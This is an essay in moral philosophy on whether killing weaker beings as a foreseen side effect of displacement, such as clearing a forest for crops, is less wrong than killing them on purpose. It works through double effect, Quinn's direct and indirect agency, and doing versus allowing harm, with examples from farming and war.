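# Displacing weaker beings as a side effect, compared with harming them on purpose

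## The question and the doctrine of double effect

Powerful agents sometimes kill weaker beings on purpose, for food or profit or to be rid of them. In other cases they want something else, such as a field or a mine, and the beings living on the site die because they lose their habitat. Moral philosophers disagree about whether causing death as a side effect is less wrong than killing on purpose. Displacement here means taking over the place or resources that other beings live on, so that they die, leave or fail to reproduce. "Weaker" means having less power over the outcome, not mattering less. Most of the debate developed around human victims, especially civilians in war. Philosophers have since extended it to animals, and it is also relevant to scenarios of AI catastrophe in which humans are the weaker party.

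This report uses a hypothetical case in which a company clears 100 hectares of forest to plant crops. Its managers know that most of the animals there will die, some under the machines and the rest from hunger, exposure or predators in the following weeks. The deaths do not benefit the company, because nobody will eat or sell the carcasses and the animals would not have raided the fields. The managers would be just as content if the forest held no animals. In another forest, a hunter kills the same number and kinds of animals for their meat.

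Clearing of this kind is common. According to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) lists habitat loss and degradation as the most commonly reported threats to wildlife, ahead of overexploitation (which includes hunting and fishing), and agriculture as the largest single cause of habitat loss. Hunting provides someone with food or money, but the deaths that follow habitat loss serve no one's purpose.

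### Goal, means and side effect

An agent's goal is what the plan is for, and the means are the steps by which the agent expects to reach it. A foreseen side effect is a result that the agent expects but neither wants nor needs for the plan to work. Philosophers count a harm as intended when it is either the goal or one of the means. So the hunter intends the deaths. He may have nothing against deer, and he might be glad to get venison some other way, but he has to kill the deer to have the meat. He cannot claim to intend only the meat, and *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in First Things, dismisses as nonsense the claim not to intend the means one has chosen. The company's managers intend the clearing and the crops, and they foresee the deaths. The distinction does not depend on certainty. The hunter can miss, so the managers may well be surer than he is that their actions will kill.

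In *Morality and Consequences*, his 1981 contribution to The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a test for telling an intended death from a foreseen one. His test is whether the agent would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that there would be no deaths. The answer depends on what else we change along with that belief. If we change nothing else, the hunter still believes that he will come home with meat, so he goes ahead, and so do the managers. If we also change everything that would have to be different for no animal to die, the managers must suppose that the forest is still standing, since they believe that clearing it is bound to kill. In that case, both the managers and the hunter call off their plans.

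Bennett's own reading lies between these. We suppose that the agent believes there will be no deaths, and we adjust the agent's beliefs about what would result from that, but not about what would have had to come before. The hunter would then stay at home, because without deaths there is no meat, while the managers would still send in the machines, because the crops would still grow. Bennett thought this was a real difference between two states of mind, but he could find no reason to give it moral weight.

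### The four conditions

The doctrine of double effect does give it weight. On this view, someone may sometimes permissibly cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic moral theologians worked the idea into a set of conditions, and the wording of Joseph Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, is one of the two that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives as traditional. A person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if all of the following hold at once:

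1. The action in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The other traditional wording, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that someone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

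Planting crops seems innocent in itself, though anyone who thinks that razing a forest is already wrong would object to the company's plan at this point. The managers intend the crops and not the animals' deaths, and the deaths contribute nothing to the crops, which come from soil, light and water. Whether the company's reason is grave enough depends on who will eat the crops, how badly they need them and what other land the company could have used. The hunter fails the test before that question arises, however hungry he is, because his good effect comes about through the bad one. This assumes that the doctrine protects deer in the first place.

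Some versions of the doctrine are stricter than others. Traditional Catholic applications forbid intentionally killing an innocent human being, however much good would result, and weigh reasons only when the death counts as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a secular version, on which a justification adequate for causing a harm as a side effect might not be adequate for causing it as a means to the same end. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a revised doctrine of this milder kind, on which the choices it opposes are harder to justify.

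The difference between an absolute ban and the secular version matters a good deal in the forest case. Suppose that the hunter's family has nothing else to eat, and that the company is growing flowers for export. An absolute ban on intended killing, if it covered deer, would still condemn the hunter. The secular version requires him to have a stronger reason than the company needs for the same number of deaths, and he has one. It therefore doesn't rank side-effect killings above intended ones in general. It compares them for a given amount of good, which is seldom the same outside constructed cases.

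### From self-defence to bystanders

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the doctrine. Augustine had seemed to rule against killing in self-defense, and Aquinas answered him in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*. He argued that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended, while the other is beside the intention". Fighting off an attacker may save the defender's life and also kill the attacker. Since the defender intends to save his own life, the act is not unlawful. But Aquinas held that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good. He also held that a private person may not intend to kill the attacker, while a soldier or an officer of justice may, so long as he does it for the public good and not out of private spite.

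Scholars disagree about whether this passage contains the modern doctrine because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the word only for a person's ultimate end, then he let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means, which the doctrine forbids. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso argued for that reading in 1937. Mangan replied that Aquinas elsewhere speaks of intending intermediate ends too, and that when Aquinas lets officials intend a death for the common good, the death must be a means.

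Macias (2022), in *The Double-Effect Principle*, sides with the doubters. He argues that medieval lawyers already accepted killing in self-defence, and that Aquinas was explaining why it is lawful, not proposing a method for weighing goods against harms. On Macias's account, theologians did that weighing under a separate tradition about choosing the lesser evil, which they applied to civilians who die in a just war. The French Dominican Charles René Billuart combined the two in the eighteenth century, and the Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury set out the modern list of conditions in 1851.

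Whoever is right about the wording, the person killed in Aquinas's article is an attacker. The animals in the forest and civilians who live beside a munitions factory attack nobody. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to cause the foreseeable death of innocent people, whether or not one intends it. If so, Aquinas would have rejected extending the doctrine from attackers to bystanders, and its modern use depends on that extension.

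Aquinas opened the same Question of the *Summa*, *Homicide*, by asking whether it is a sin to kill animals and plants, and he answered that it is not, because they exist for human use. Someone who kills another man's ox commits theft against the owner, not homicide. On this view, the company that clears the forest and the hunter are equally innocent. Applying the doctrine to the cleared forest therefore requires a premise that its founders rejected, that an animal's death is a harm that needs justification.

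### The two bombers

The standard illustration comes from war. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two bombings in which the bombers' movements, the deaths and the outcome of the war are the same, and only the intention differs. A military facility stands next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber, who is fighting in a just war, bombs the facility to destroy it, knowing that the blast will also kill the children. The terror bomber drops the same bombs on the same facility because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to bring down the hospital. He wants the children's deaths to frighten their government into surrendering.

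Most people judge that the tactical bomber may go ahead, if the military gain is large enough, and that the terror bomber may not. Defenders of the doctrine treat that pair of verdicts as their best evidence, since they have held everything else fixed. The managers stand where the tactical bomber stands. The hunter resembles the terror bomber in that his plan needs the deaths, though he does not use them to frighten anyone, and that may be one reason why hunting strikes most people as nothing like terrorism even when the structure is the same. (Another reason is that the victims are deer.)

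Philosophers who agree about the bombers still disagree about the doctrine. According to McMahan, moral philosophers broadly accepted that intention can affect whether an act is permissible until about forty years before he wrote, and by 2009 the doctrine had probably become a minority position among them. McMahan thinks the critics have not made their case. He also notes that few people have ever thought a good intention can make a wrong act permissible, while many have thought a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong, a difference that people tend to forget.

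### "We did not mean to"

The doctrine does not excuse a harm merely because the agent did not intend it, though people often read it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physician, who may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine even if she wants only to relieve the pain. The harm has to be in proportion to the good, and any plausible version of the doctrine also requires the agent to look for less harmful ways to achieve that good. Aquinas held a similar view even of accidents. In the article after the one on self-defence, he wrote that someone who kills by chance while doing lawful work is guilty if he did not take due care, but not otherwise.

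The managers are harder to excuse than someone who kills by accident, because they foresaw the deaths. Bennett remarks that the tactical bomber would rather have the civilian deaths than give up the raid, and that he needs "a pretty good excuse" for this. The managers, likewise, prefer a cleared forest with dead animals to a standing one. To defend themselves, they have to explain what the crops are for and why they had to grow them there, because wishing the animals no harm is not a defence.

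A related mistake is to treat harm that is foreseen but not intended as harm that is merely allowed. Bennett objects that, on this view, a tactical bomber who drops bombs on people does not kill them but lets them die. Whether people act is a separate question from what they intend, and the managers acted. The doctrine also does not make every intended harm wrong. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient intends the loss of the leg and regrets it, but does the right thing.

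### Three things "less wrong" can mean

Someone who says that the clearing is less wrong than the hunt might mean that it is less bad for the animals, that it is easier to justify, or that the people who did it deserve less blame. People confuse these claims, but the arguments for them are quite different.

A deer shot by a hunter loses the rest of its life and whatever would have been good in it, and so does a deer that dies because the forest is gone. The managers' intentions don't change that loss, just as the children in the hospital are equally dead whichever bomber killed them. One death may hurt more than the other, since a good shot is probably quicker than starvation, but that difference comes from the manner of dying rather than the intention. So if "less wrong" means that the victims lose less, it is false when the deaths are otherwise alike. The remaining dispute is about justification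 and blame.

To ask whether the clearing is easier to justify is to ask whether a smaller benefit would be enough to permit it. The doctrine claims that it would, and a person who accepts the doctrine could use it to decide whether to act. Bennett thought that morality guides a person by telling her what she may do and what counts as a good reason for it, and that her intentions matter only afterwards, when others decide how much to blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to T. M. Scanlon the similar view that a bad intention can show what was faulty in someone's reasoning without making a permissible act impermissible.

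Whether an act is permissible does not settle how we should judge the person who did it. Suppose that the crops are needed and the clearing is justified, but one manager voted for it because he liked the thought of the animals dying. On Scanlon's view the clearing is still permissible, but there is something badly wrong with how that manager decided. Or suppose that the managers relied in good faith on a survey that wrongly showed the forest to be almost empty. They may then have cleared it without an adequate justification and yet deserve very little blame. The managers in the original case lack this excuse, because they knew what lived there.

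## Using a victim, removing an obstacle and harming as a side effect

To compare the hunter with the managers, we have to know which deaths each intends. Bennett's test separated the two clearly, but he also showed how someone who plainly kills on purpose could deny intending anyone's death.

### The bomber who needs civilians only to seem dead

The terror bomber wants to frighten a government into surrendering by killing its civilians. Bennett pointed out that, strictly, nobody has to die for this to work. The government only has to believe that the civilians are dead until it surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, supposes that the civilians hide in deep shelters without their government's knowledge and come out unhurt after the surrender. The bomber would still have got everything he wanted. So he can say that he intends the civilians to seem dead and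 merely foresees their actual deaths, since he knows no other way to make them seem dead.

McMahan calls the idea behind this defence the narrow conception of an intended means. On this view, an agent intends only what he believes to be minimally necessary for his end. Very few killings would then count as intended, because the death itself seldom brings about the result the killer wants. The hunter could offer the same defence. He needs the deer's muscle, and would eat just as well if he could take it and leave the deer alive. If we accept the defence, the terror bomber and the hunter both merely foresee the deaths, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes them from the tactical bomber and the managers.

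The natural answer is that the deaths are too close to the explosion for the bomber to say he didn't intend them. Philippa Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine of double effect would have to say something like this, but she asked what the criterion of closeness would be. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) describe closeness as a way of transferring the intention from what the agent strictly aims at to the harm that results, and they find it obscure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has clearly resolved the problem.

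Relying on closeness also makes it hard for the doctrine's defenders to keep a conclusion that many of them want. Followers of Aquinas hold that a woman who can stop an attacker only with a flame-thrower may intend to disable him while merely foreseeing his death. McMahan objects that the attacker's death is about as close to his being disabled as the civilians' deaths are to their seeming dead. Anyone who says that the bomber must intend the civilians' deaths may therefore have to say that the woman must intend her attacker's death.

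Suppose a bulldozer in the forest pushes over a hollow tree and crushes the squirrels inside. The managers intend to fell the tree, and the crushing is very close to the felling. A loose standard of closeness would therefore imply that they also intend the squirrels' deaths, while a strict standard would imply that the hunter doesn't intend his prey's death.

### Quinn's classification

Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness. He accepted that the terror bomber might not strictly intend the civilians' deaths, and looked instead at what the bomber intends to do to them. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and this involvement contributes to their harm. Otherwise, it is indirect.

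The terror bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and being hit kills them. That is enough for direct agency, even if he only wanted them to look dead. The tactical bomber intends nothing for the children in the hospital. The hunter intends his bullet to enter the deer, so it doesn't matter whether he also intends the deer to die. The managers intend something for the trees and the soil but nothing for the squirrels, however close the squirrels are to the tree.

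Quinn then divided direct agency into two kinds. It is opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as the terror bomber does, since he needs the civilians to frighten the government. It is eliminative when the agent aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents, as when a gamekeeper shoots foxes to protect his pheasants. Quinn thought that, other things being equal, opportunistic agency is the hardest to justify, eliminative agency is somewhat easier, and indirect agency is the easiest. His reason was that in direct agency the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes.

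Quinn's doctrine is of the milder kind, so the ranking does not settle which acts are permissible. A sufficiently grave reason could still justify killing someone opportunistically, and a trivial reason might not justify killing someone indirectly.

### Objections to the width of the category

Quinn drops the requirement that the agent intend harm, so his category includes many acts that seem innocent or even admirable, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of the traditional doctrine say that the soldier foresees his death but does not intend it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means of saving the others, and that we should say the same of the soldier who jumps.

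Kagan was arguing against the traditional doctrine, but his example is also a problem for Quinn. The soldier deliberately involves himself in something that kills him, and the others survive because he is involved. The same goes for many people who kill an attacker with overwhelming force. If these acts are permissible, indirect agency can't be the reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes this to cast doubt on double effect as an explanation of such cases. An earlier version of the entry suggested that this may be the right result, since the doctrine might be easier to defend if it excused fewer killings.

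In McMahan's example, a court summons someone for jury duty, deliberately involving her in its business and harming her by restricting her liberty. This looks like direct agency, yet there is nothing wrong with it. Quinn's remedy was to count direct agency against an act only if the act would violate a right even without the intention. McMahan thinks this excuses too many people. In one of his cases, someone sends a rich uncle out into a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him and bring an early inheritance, and it does. Asking him to close the windows does not violate his rights, so Quinn has no special objection to it.

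McMahan instead looks for features of a case that cancel the usual objection to direct agency. Jurors have a duty to serve, some people consent to what is done to them, and others are guilty of something. Consent could explain why we admire the soldier who jumps and condemn the person who shoves a comrade. None of these features applies to a hunted deer, which has not consented, has no duty to be killed and has done nothing wrong. The human cases in which Quinn's category looks too wide therefore give little reason to narrow it for animals. His restriction to rights matters much more, because anyone who denies that animals have rights against being killed can accept his whole ranking and still see no special objection to the hunt.

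Fischer and colleagues raise a more technical problem for Quinn's definition of direct harmful agency. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library without Sam there, so he sends Sam to the coffeehouse by making up a story about music there. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has violated Sam's minor right not to be deceived, and he has deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose and led to Sam's death. This is direct harmful agency by Quinn's definition, but nobody would put Jack in the same category as the terror bomber.

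Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the part of the victim's involvement that is useful to the agent. This would excuse Jack, who needed Sam out of the library, because Sam died on the road. But it would also excuse the terror bomber, who needed the civilians to seem dead, because they died from actually being bombed. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to specify how closely the harm must be connected to what the agent intends, which is the problem he was trying to avoid.

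McMahan's revised definition is probably the best repair. He counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends an effect on the victim that is itself harmful, that the agent believes is harmful under another description, or that the agent believes is sufficient in the circumstances for a significant harm or a high probability of one. The terror bomber believes that landing bombs on people is enough to kill them, while Jack has no such belief about a trip to a coffeehouse. The definition again links the intended effect to the harm, but through the agent's beliefs about cause and effect, which are easier to establish than closeness.

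### Slaughter, culling, dairy cows and harvesters

Quinn wrote about human victims, but Tank and Thiele (2019) apply his classification to farming in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Killing Animals for Food*. They assume that people must eat and that nobody can currently feed the human population without killing animals. This is a problem for theories such as the philosopher Tom Regan's, on which animals have a right to respectful treatment and we have at least a presumptive duty not to kill them. If some killing is unavoidable, such theories tend to become a rule to kill as few animals as possible. Tank and Thiele wanted a principle that distinguishes killings by something other than their number.

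Quinn's own wording varies, so they fixed a set of conditions:

- (a) The agent involves the victim in something, in one or more ways.
- (b) At least one of those involvements leads to harm for the victim.
- (c) In direct agency, the agent intends the involvement that leads to the harm. In indirect agency, the agent intends none of the involvements, or only ones that do not lead to the harm.
- (d) In opportunistic agency, the victim's presence is an opportunity for the agent, and the agent sees it that way. In eliminative agency, the victim's presence is a difficulty, and the agent sees it that way.

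An act that meets conditions (a) and (b) is harmful agency of some kind. Condition (c) separates direct from indirect agency, and (d) applies only to acts that are direct under (c).

To apply (d), Tank and Thiele suggest imagining that the animal suddenly vanishes. If that would be bad for the agent, the animal was an opportunity, and if it would be good for the agent, the animal was a difficulty. They add that we should describe the agent's aim positively, for example as producing milk or protecting a forest. If we describe it as solving a problem, every difficulty becomes an opportunity to solve something, and we can no longer distinguish the two kinds of direct agency.

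A slaughterhouse worker who uses a stud gun on a pig intentionally involves the pig in something that kills it, whatever she thinks about the harm. If the pig vanished, she would have no meat. The killing is therefore opportunistic, and Tank and Thiele say the same of nearly all meat production and of hunting for meat.

They next consider deer in German national parks. There are too few large predators to keep the deer in check, and too many deer would destroy most of the young trees, so hunters shoot some of the deer. If a hunter's only aim is to protect the forest, the hunter would welcome the deer's disappearance, and the killing is eliminative. It is still eliminative if someone later eats the venison, as long as getting venison was not part of the aim.

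A hunter who wants both the forest and the venison is harder to classify. Tank and Thiele offer two solutions but don't commit to either. We could judge her by the aim that is hardest to justify, so that wanting the meat at all makes the killing opportunistic. Or we could judge her by the least objectionable set of her aims that would have been enough to motivate her, so that a hunter who would have shot the deer for the forest's sake alone counts as eliminative. Tank and Thiele think the first, harsher approach is somewhat closer to Quinn's wording.

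A farmer kills an old dairy cow that no longer gives enough milk to pay for her feed. Whether the killing is eliminative or opportunistic can depend on how we describe the farmer's aim. Tank and Thiele describe it as producing milk as profitably as possible, and they compare the costs of keeping the cow with the price of her remains. The killing is eliminative if the farmer kills her mainly to save money on feed and shelter, and opportunistic if selling the carcass brings in more than the slaughter costs.

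This result is odd because a rise in the price of pet food could make the killing harder to justify, although nothing has changed for the cow or in the farmer's attitude to her. The result also depends on treating profit as a single aim. If we describe the farmer as having two aims, saving on feed and selling the carcass, then the killing is opportunistic under the harsher approach to mixed aims, whatever the price of pet food. Quinn's distinction is much clearer for the pig and the park deer than for a business that adds everything up in money.

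Finally, a combine harvester runs over mice hidden in the crop. The driver involves the mice and the involvement kills them, so this is harmful agency. But the killing is indirect, because she doesn't intend to hit the mice and would be happy to miss them all. Tank and Thiele say the killing is still indirect even if she sees a particular mouse and drives on because she doesn't want to slow down.

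These verdicts concern only the condition that the agent must not intend the harm, which is the second of three in Tank and Thiele's version of the doctrine and combines the second and third of Mangan's four. They think that food producers' aims are usually acceptable, and they set proportionality aside because it would require a complicated assessment of consequences. So they have not shown that the harvest is permissible. They tentatively conclude that meat production seems impermissible in most contexts, because nearly all of it falls in the category that is hardest to justify. That conclusion needs a further premise about how much people gain from meat and what they could eat instead. Without it, we know that meat producers need a stronger justification than the grain farmer does for the same number of deaths, but not whether they have one.

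### What the vanishing test cannot settle

The vanishing test is not enough on its own. Mice eat grain, so the farmer would be pleased if every mouse in the field vanished the night before the harvest, just as the park hunter would be pleased to find the deer gone. If we used only this test, we would have to call the harvester deaths eliminative.

The driver is not removing mice, though. If the mice were still in the field and the harvester somehow missed them all, the driver would still bring in the whole crop. If the park hunter misses the deer, she has achieved nothing, and Tank and Thiele point out that she would not have pulled the trigger if there had been no chance of hitting it. Condition (c) is about whether the agent's plan requires doing something to the victim, and to find that out we have to imagine the victim present but untouched. Imagining it gone tells us instead whether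 the agent would like it to be there.

Someone can therefore be glad that an animal is gone without having intended what happened to it. The farmer may be pleased to hear that the harvester killed some mice. But if he then tells the driver to work inwards from the edges so that the mice can't escape, he is using the route to kill them. The killing is now eliminative, even if the machine is the same and no more mice die than before.

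### Poisoned rodents, a flooded valley and the cleared forest

Tank and Thiele mention that pesticides kill rodents and birds, but they do not classify those deaths. Hampton, Hyndman and colleagues (2021) report in *Animal Harms and Food Production* that rodent control is particularly common in grain growing, most often with anticoagulant poisons. A farmer who puts out bait needs the mice to eat it, so he intends the involvement that kills them. The mice are a difficulty because they eat the grain, so poisoning them is eliminative. Birds of prey also die from eating poisoned rodents. The farmer does not need the birds to eat anything, so their deaths are indirect.

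This makes the contrast between meat and crops less clear than the harvester example suggests. Tank and Thiele's example does show that farmers can kill animals in food production without direct agency. But a loaf of bread may well come from a farm where some mice died under the harvester and others from poison. If Quinn's ranking is right, poisoning mice is still easier to justify than slaughtering the same number of pigs, since nobody is using the mice, but it is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect of harvesting.

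Flooding a valley for irrigation water harms animals indirectly. The rising water drowns some in their burrows and covers the places where others feed, but the engineers only want the water, and the reservoir would be just as full if every animal escaped. Dams can also harm animals far from the flooded land. Hampton and colleagues report that in Australia's Murrumbidgee valley, the number of waterbirds counted in annual aerial surveys fell by 90% over 19 years because of damming for irrigation. These losses are also indirect, despite their size, because the irrigators had no use for the birds' disappearance.

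Suppose the engineers trap as many of the valley's animals as they can and release them in a neighbouring forest, where a few die from the stress of the move. The engineers intended the move, and it led to those deaths. Taken literally, (c) therefore implies that they harmed the rescued animals directly and the animals they left to drown only indirectly. It would be absurd to conclude that the rescue needs a stronger justification than the drowning. Fischer and colleagues noticed that Quinn's wording has this kind of consequence when an agent intends something good for the victims. McMahan's definition avoids this consequence, as long as the engineers believe that the animals they move will probably survive.

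The cleared forest is also a case of indirect agency. The managers cause the animals' deaths by crushing some and removing the food and shelter of the others, but they do not intend to do anything to the animals. If the animals could live unharmed among the crops without eating any, the company would lose nothing. Calling the deaths indirect means only that the managers do not use the animals or aim to remove them. It leaves open whether destroying a habitat counts as killing.

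The verdict also depends on why the company clears the land. Suppose a rancher bulldozes a patch of scrub because it shelters wild dogs that attack his sheep. The machines do what they did in the company's forest, and the dogs die of the same causes as the animals there. But the rancher destroys the dogs' shelter to get rid of them, so their deaths are eliminative. The other animals in the scrub, which he doesn't care about, die indirectly.

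### From clearing land to keeping animals out

The company's case included the assumption that the animals would not raid the fields. Real farmers can seldom count on that. Hampton and colleagues describe conflict with wild grazing or omnivorous animals over crops as common, and they list some of the ways people respond. Farmers in the United States cull wild pigs. People in southern Africa and southern Asia harass or kill elephants and monkeys that raid crops. In Mauritius, people cull flying foxes to protect mango and lychee orchards. Some Australian orchards have had grids designed to electrocute flying foxes.

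Each of these is eliminative. A pig that survives the clearing and comes back to eat the maize is now in the way, and shooting it serves the company's purpose only if the shot hits. The managers may have had nothing against the same pig a month earlier, and they do not hate pigs now. But they are growing maize, which pigs eat, and that gives them a reason to act against the animals.

Fences are a less clear case. Hampton and colleagues class deaths by entanglement in fences as unintended. A kangaroo that dies caught in the wire is an indirect victim, because the farmer needed it to stay outside, not to get caught. But fences also cut animals off from water and other resources. If animals die of thirst because the fence works, they die from the exclusion that the farmer intended, and (c) and (d) make the killing eliminative. In South Africa, electric fences frequently kill tortoises and pangolins,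 which stay still when shocked instead of fleeing. The farmer intends the shock but not the long exposure that kills them, because he wants them to leave. It is debatable whether the intended shock makes their deaths direct. McMahan's definition would make the answer depend on whether the farmer knew what the fence was likely to do to them.

The clearing is usually over quickly, but the farm may last for decades, and someone has to defend it throughout. Displacement therefore seldom stays entirely incidental when the displaced animals want what the new occupier has. The evidence for this is a list of common practices, with many examples from Australia, and Hampton and colleagues do not estimate how many clearings lead to culling or fencing. The shift to deliberate harm also affects only some species. A tree frog that cannot live in a maize field does not come back to raid it, so its death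 remains a side effect.

If the managers did not expect the pigs to return, the clearing and the shooting seem to be separate acts, and the shooting doesn't seem to change the moral character of the clearing. But a company that has farmed in the region before knows that the pigs will return, and its budget may already include fences and rifles. Its plan is then to take the land and remove any animals that try to use it. The managers can still say that the deaths during the clearing are indirect, but they can't describe the whole project that way. Saying that shooting is cheaper than fencing wouldn't help them, because that only explains how they chose to remove the animals.

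### Sorting harms by cause instead of by intention

In animal welfare science, *Four types of activities that affect animals* (Fraser and MacRae, 2011) distinguishes keeping animals (type 1), harming them deliberately (type 2), harming them directly but unintentionally (type 3), and harming them indirectly by disturbing ecological systems (type 4). Hampton and colleagues applied these types to 16 forms of food production.

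"Direct" means different things in the two schemes. Quinn's direct agency depends on what the agent intends for the victim. For Fraser and MacRae, a harm can be direct and unintended, because "direct" describes the causal route from the activity to the animal. They would count a mouse's death under a harvester as a direct harm, while Quinn would count it as a result of indirect agency. The table below compares the two schemes. The verdicts on slaughter, culling and harvesting in the middle column are Tank and Thiele's, and the others follow from applying their conditions as above.

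| Activity | Kind of agency | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughtering pigs for meat | Opportunistic | 2 |
| Culling deer to protect trees | Eliminative | 2 |
| Poisoning rodents | Eliminative | 2 |
| Harvesting a field with mice in it | Indirect | 3 |
| Flooding a valley for irrigation | Indirect | 3 (Hampton and colleagues) or 4 (Fraser and MacRae) |
| Clearing a forest for crops | Indirect | 3 (Hampton and colleagues) or 4 (Fraser and MacRae) |
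| Shooting animals that return | Eliminative | 2 |

Fraser and MacRae give habitat destruction as an example of type 4, while Hampton and colleagues put land clearing and damming under type 3. Clearing a forest can cause both kinds of death. An animal crushed by a bulldozer dies directly, in the causal sense, while one that starves three weeks later dies because its surroundings have changed. Quinn's scheme treats the two deaths alike, because the managers did not intend anything to happen to either animal.

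Quinn thought that using a victim is harder to justify than removing an obstacle, but Fraser and MacRae put slaughter, culling and poisoning together in type 2. They give each type a different task and do not rank the types by how wrong they are. For deliberate harm, the task is to avoid adding further harms, such as suffering, to the intended ones. For unintended harm, it is to find out what harm people are causing, motivate them to avoid it and find less harmful ways to reach the same goals. The managers could accept this scheme without conceding that clearing is as bad as hunting.

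Hampton and colleagues suggest that someone who cares about the difference between intended and foreseen harm may worry more about hunted animals than about wild animals living around farmland. They also report that unintended effects of human activity kill and injure far more animals than many of the deliberate practices that usually raise moral concern. According to imperfect estimates, pet cats and window collisions are the leading causes of death and injury for wild birds in the United States, and hunting and pest control do far less harm.

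## Whether taking a habitat is killing, and whether the land was the animals' own

Quinn's classification puts the crushed squirrel and the starving one together, but many philosophers would separate the two deaths because they think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing. If they are right, it matters whether the managers killed the starving squirrel or only let it die. The managers' intentions don't settle this, since people can also let someone die on purpose.

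### Foot's alternative to double effect

Foot (1967), who had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, argued in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them explains most of the cases that had made the doctrine attractive. In one of her examples, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge has an innocent man executed for a crime. In another, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge should not frame anybody. According to double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped.

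Foot's explanation relies on negative duties, which are to refrain from things like killing and robbing, and positive duties, which are to do something for people, such as looking after one's children. She stretched the second term to cover charity. The driver will injure someone whichever track he takes, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

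Both explanations give the same verdicts here, so Foot needed a case where they would differ. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death would help no one, so it would be only a side effect. Foot still thought making the gas was quite different from giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs all of it, and that the dead man's relatives would probably win if they sued. She concluded that intention plays only a subsidiary role in such cases, although she allowed that our revulsion at using someone might sometimes be decisive.

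The animals in the forest are in much the same position as the gassed patient, since their deaths are also a useless and predictable result of making something that others need. If the crops will feed hungry people, the managers are injuring some beings to bring aid to others, and not wanting the deaths is a weak defence. The hunter who feeds his family is doing the same. Foot's view therefore treats the hunter and the managers alike, while double effect separates them. She was writing about duties to human beings, so this also assumes that we owe animals a similar duty not to injure them. A company that grows flowers for export is not bringing anyone aid, and Foot thought that earning a living could not justify causing innocent deaths, whether intended or only foreseen.

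Foot's explanation has a well-known gap. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the tram example so that a bystander must either turn the tram, killing one person, or let five die. Killing the one still seems permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a reply from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagines five people on each track. The bystander clearly must not turn the tram then, which would be strange if killing and letting die were equally easy to justify. So the distinction seems to matter, even if something about the bystander's situation can override it. That something probably doesn't apply to the managers, because the bystander redirects an existing danger and the managers create a new one.

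### The animals that starve

Tank and Thiele left the doctrine of doing and allowing out of their study of food production because, they say, people actively bring about all the killings it discusses. That is true of a pig killed in a slaughterhouse or a mouse crushed by a harvester. In the forest, it is clearly true only of the animals that the machines hit. The others walk or fly away from the clearing and die because they can no longer find food or shelter. The managers could say that they only removed some trees, and that hunger and foxes killed these animals.

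Foot's account of allowing gives them some support. She distinguished two kinds. One is failing to prevent something, and the other is removing an obstacle that is holding back a train of events, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets water flow. If the forest was keeping the squirrel from starving, then the managers removed an obstacle and so allowed the squirrel to starve.

Philosophers discuss this problem using cases in which someone removes the net under a falling person or unplugs a respirator. The Stanford entry describes four approaches to these cases. Quinn and Bennett treat all of them as doing harm, because the harm results from something the agent does. On that approach, the managers killed the squirrel that starved, just as they killed the one that was crushed.

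Samuel Rickless, by contrast, treats them all as allowing harm. He thinks removing a net seems like killing mainly because we imagine a malicious person doing it. He doesn't say the same of a hangman who opens a trapdoor, since nothing threatened the condemned man until the lever moved. It is hard to say whether the forest is more like the net or the trapdoor. Every animal starves if it stops eating, so the forest could be like the net, keeping off a hunger that always threatened the squirrel. But if the mere need to eat counts as an existing threat, then a kidnapper who locks someone in a cellar without food is also only allowing him to starve. It would be very odd to accept that in order to excuse the managers.

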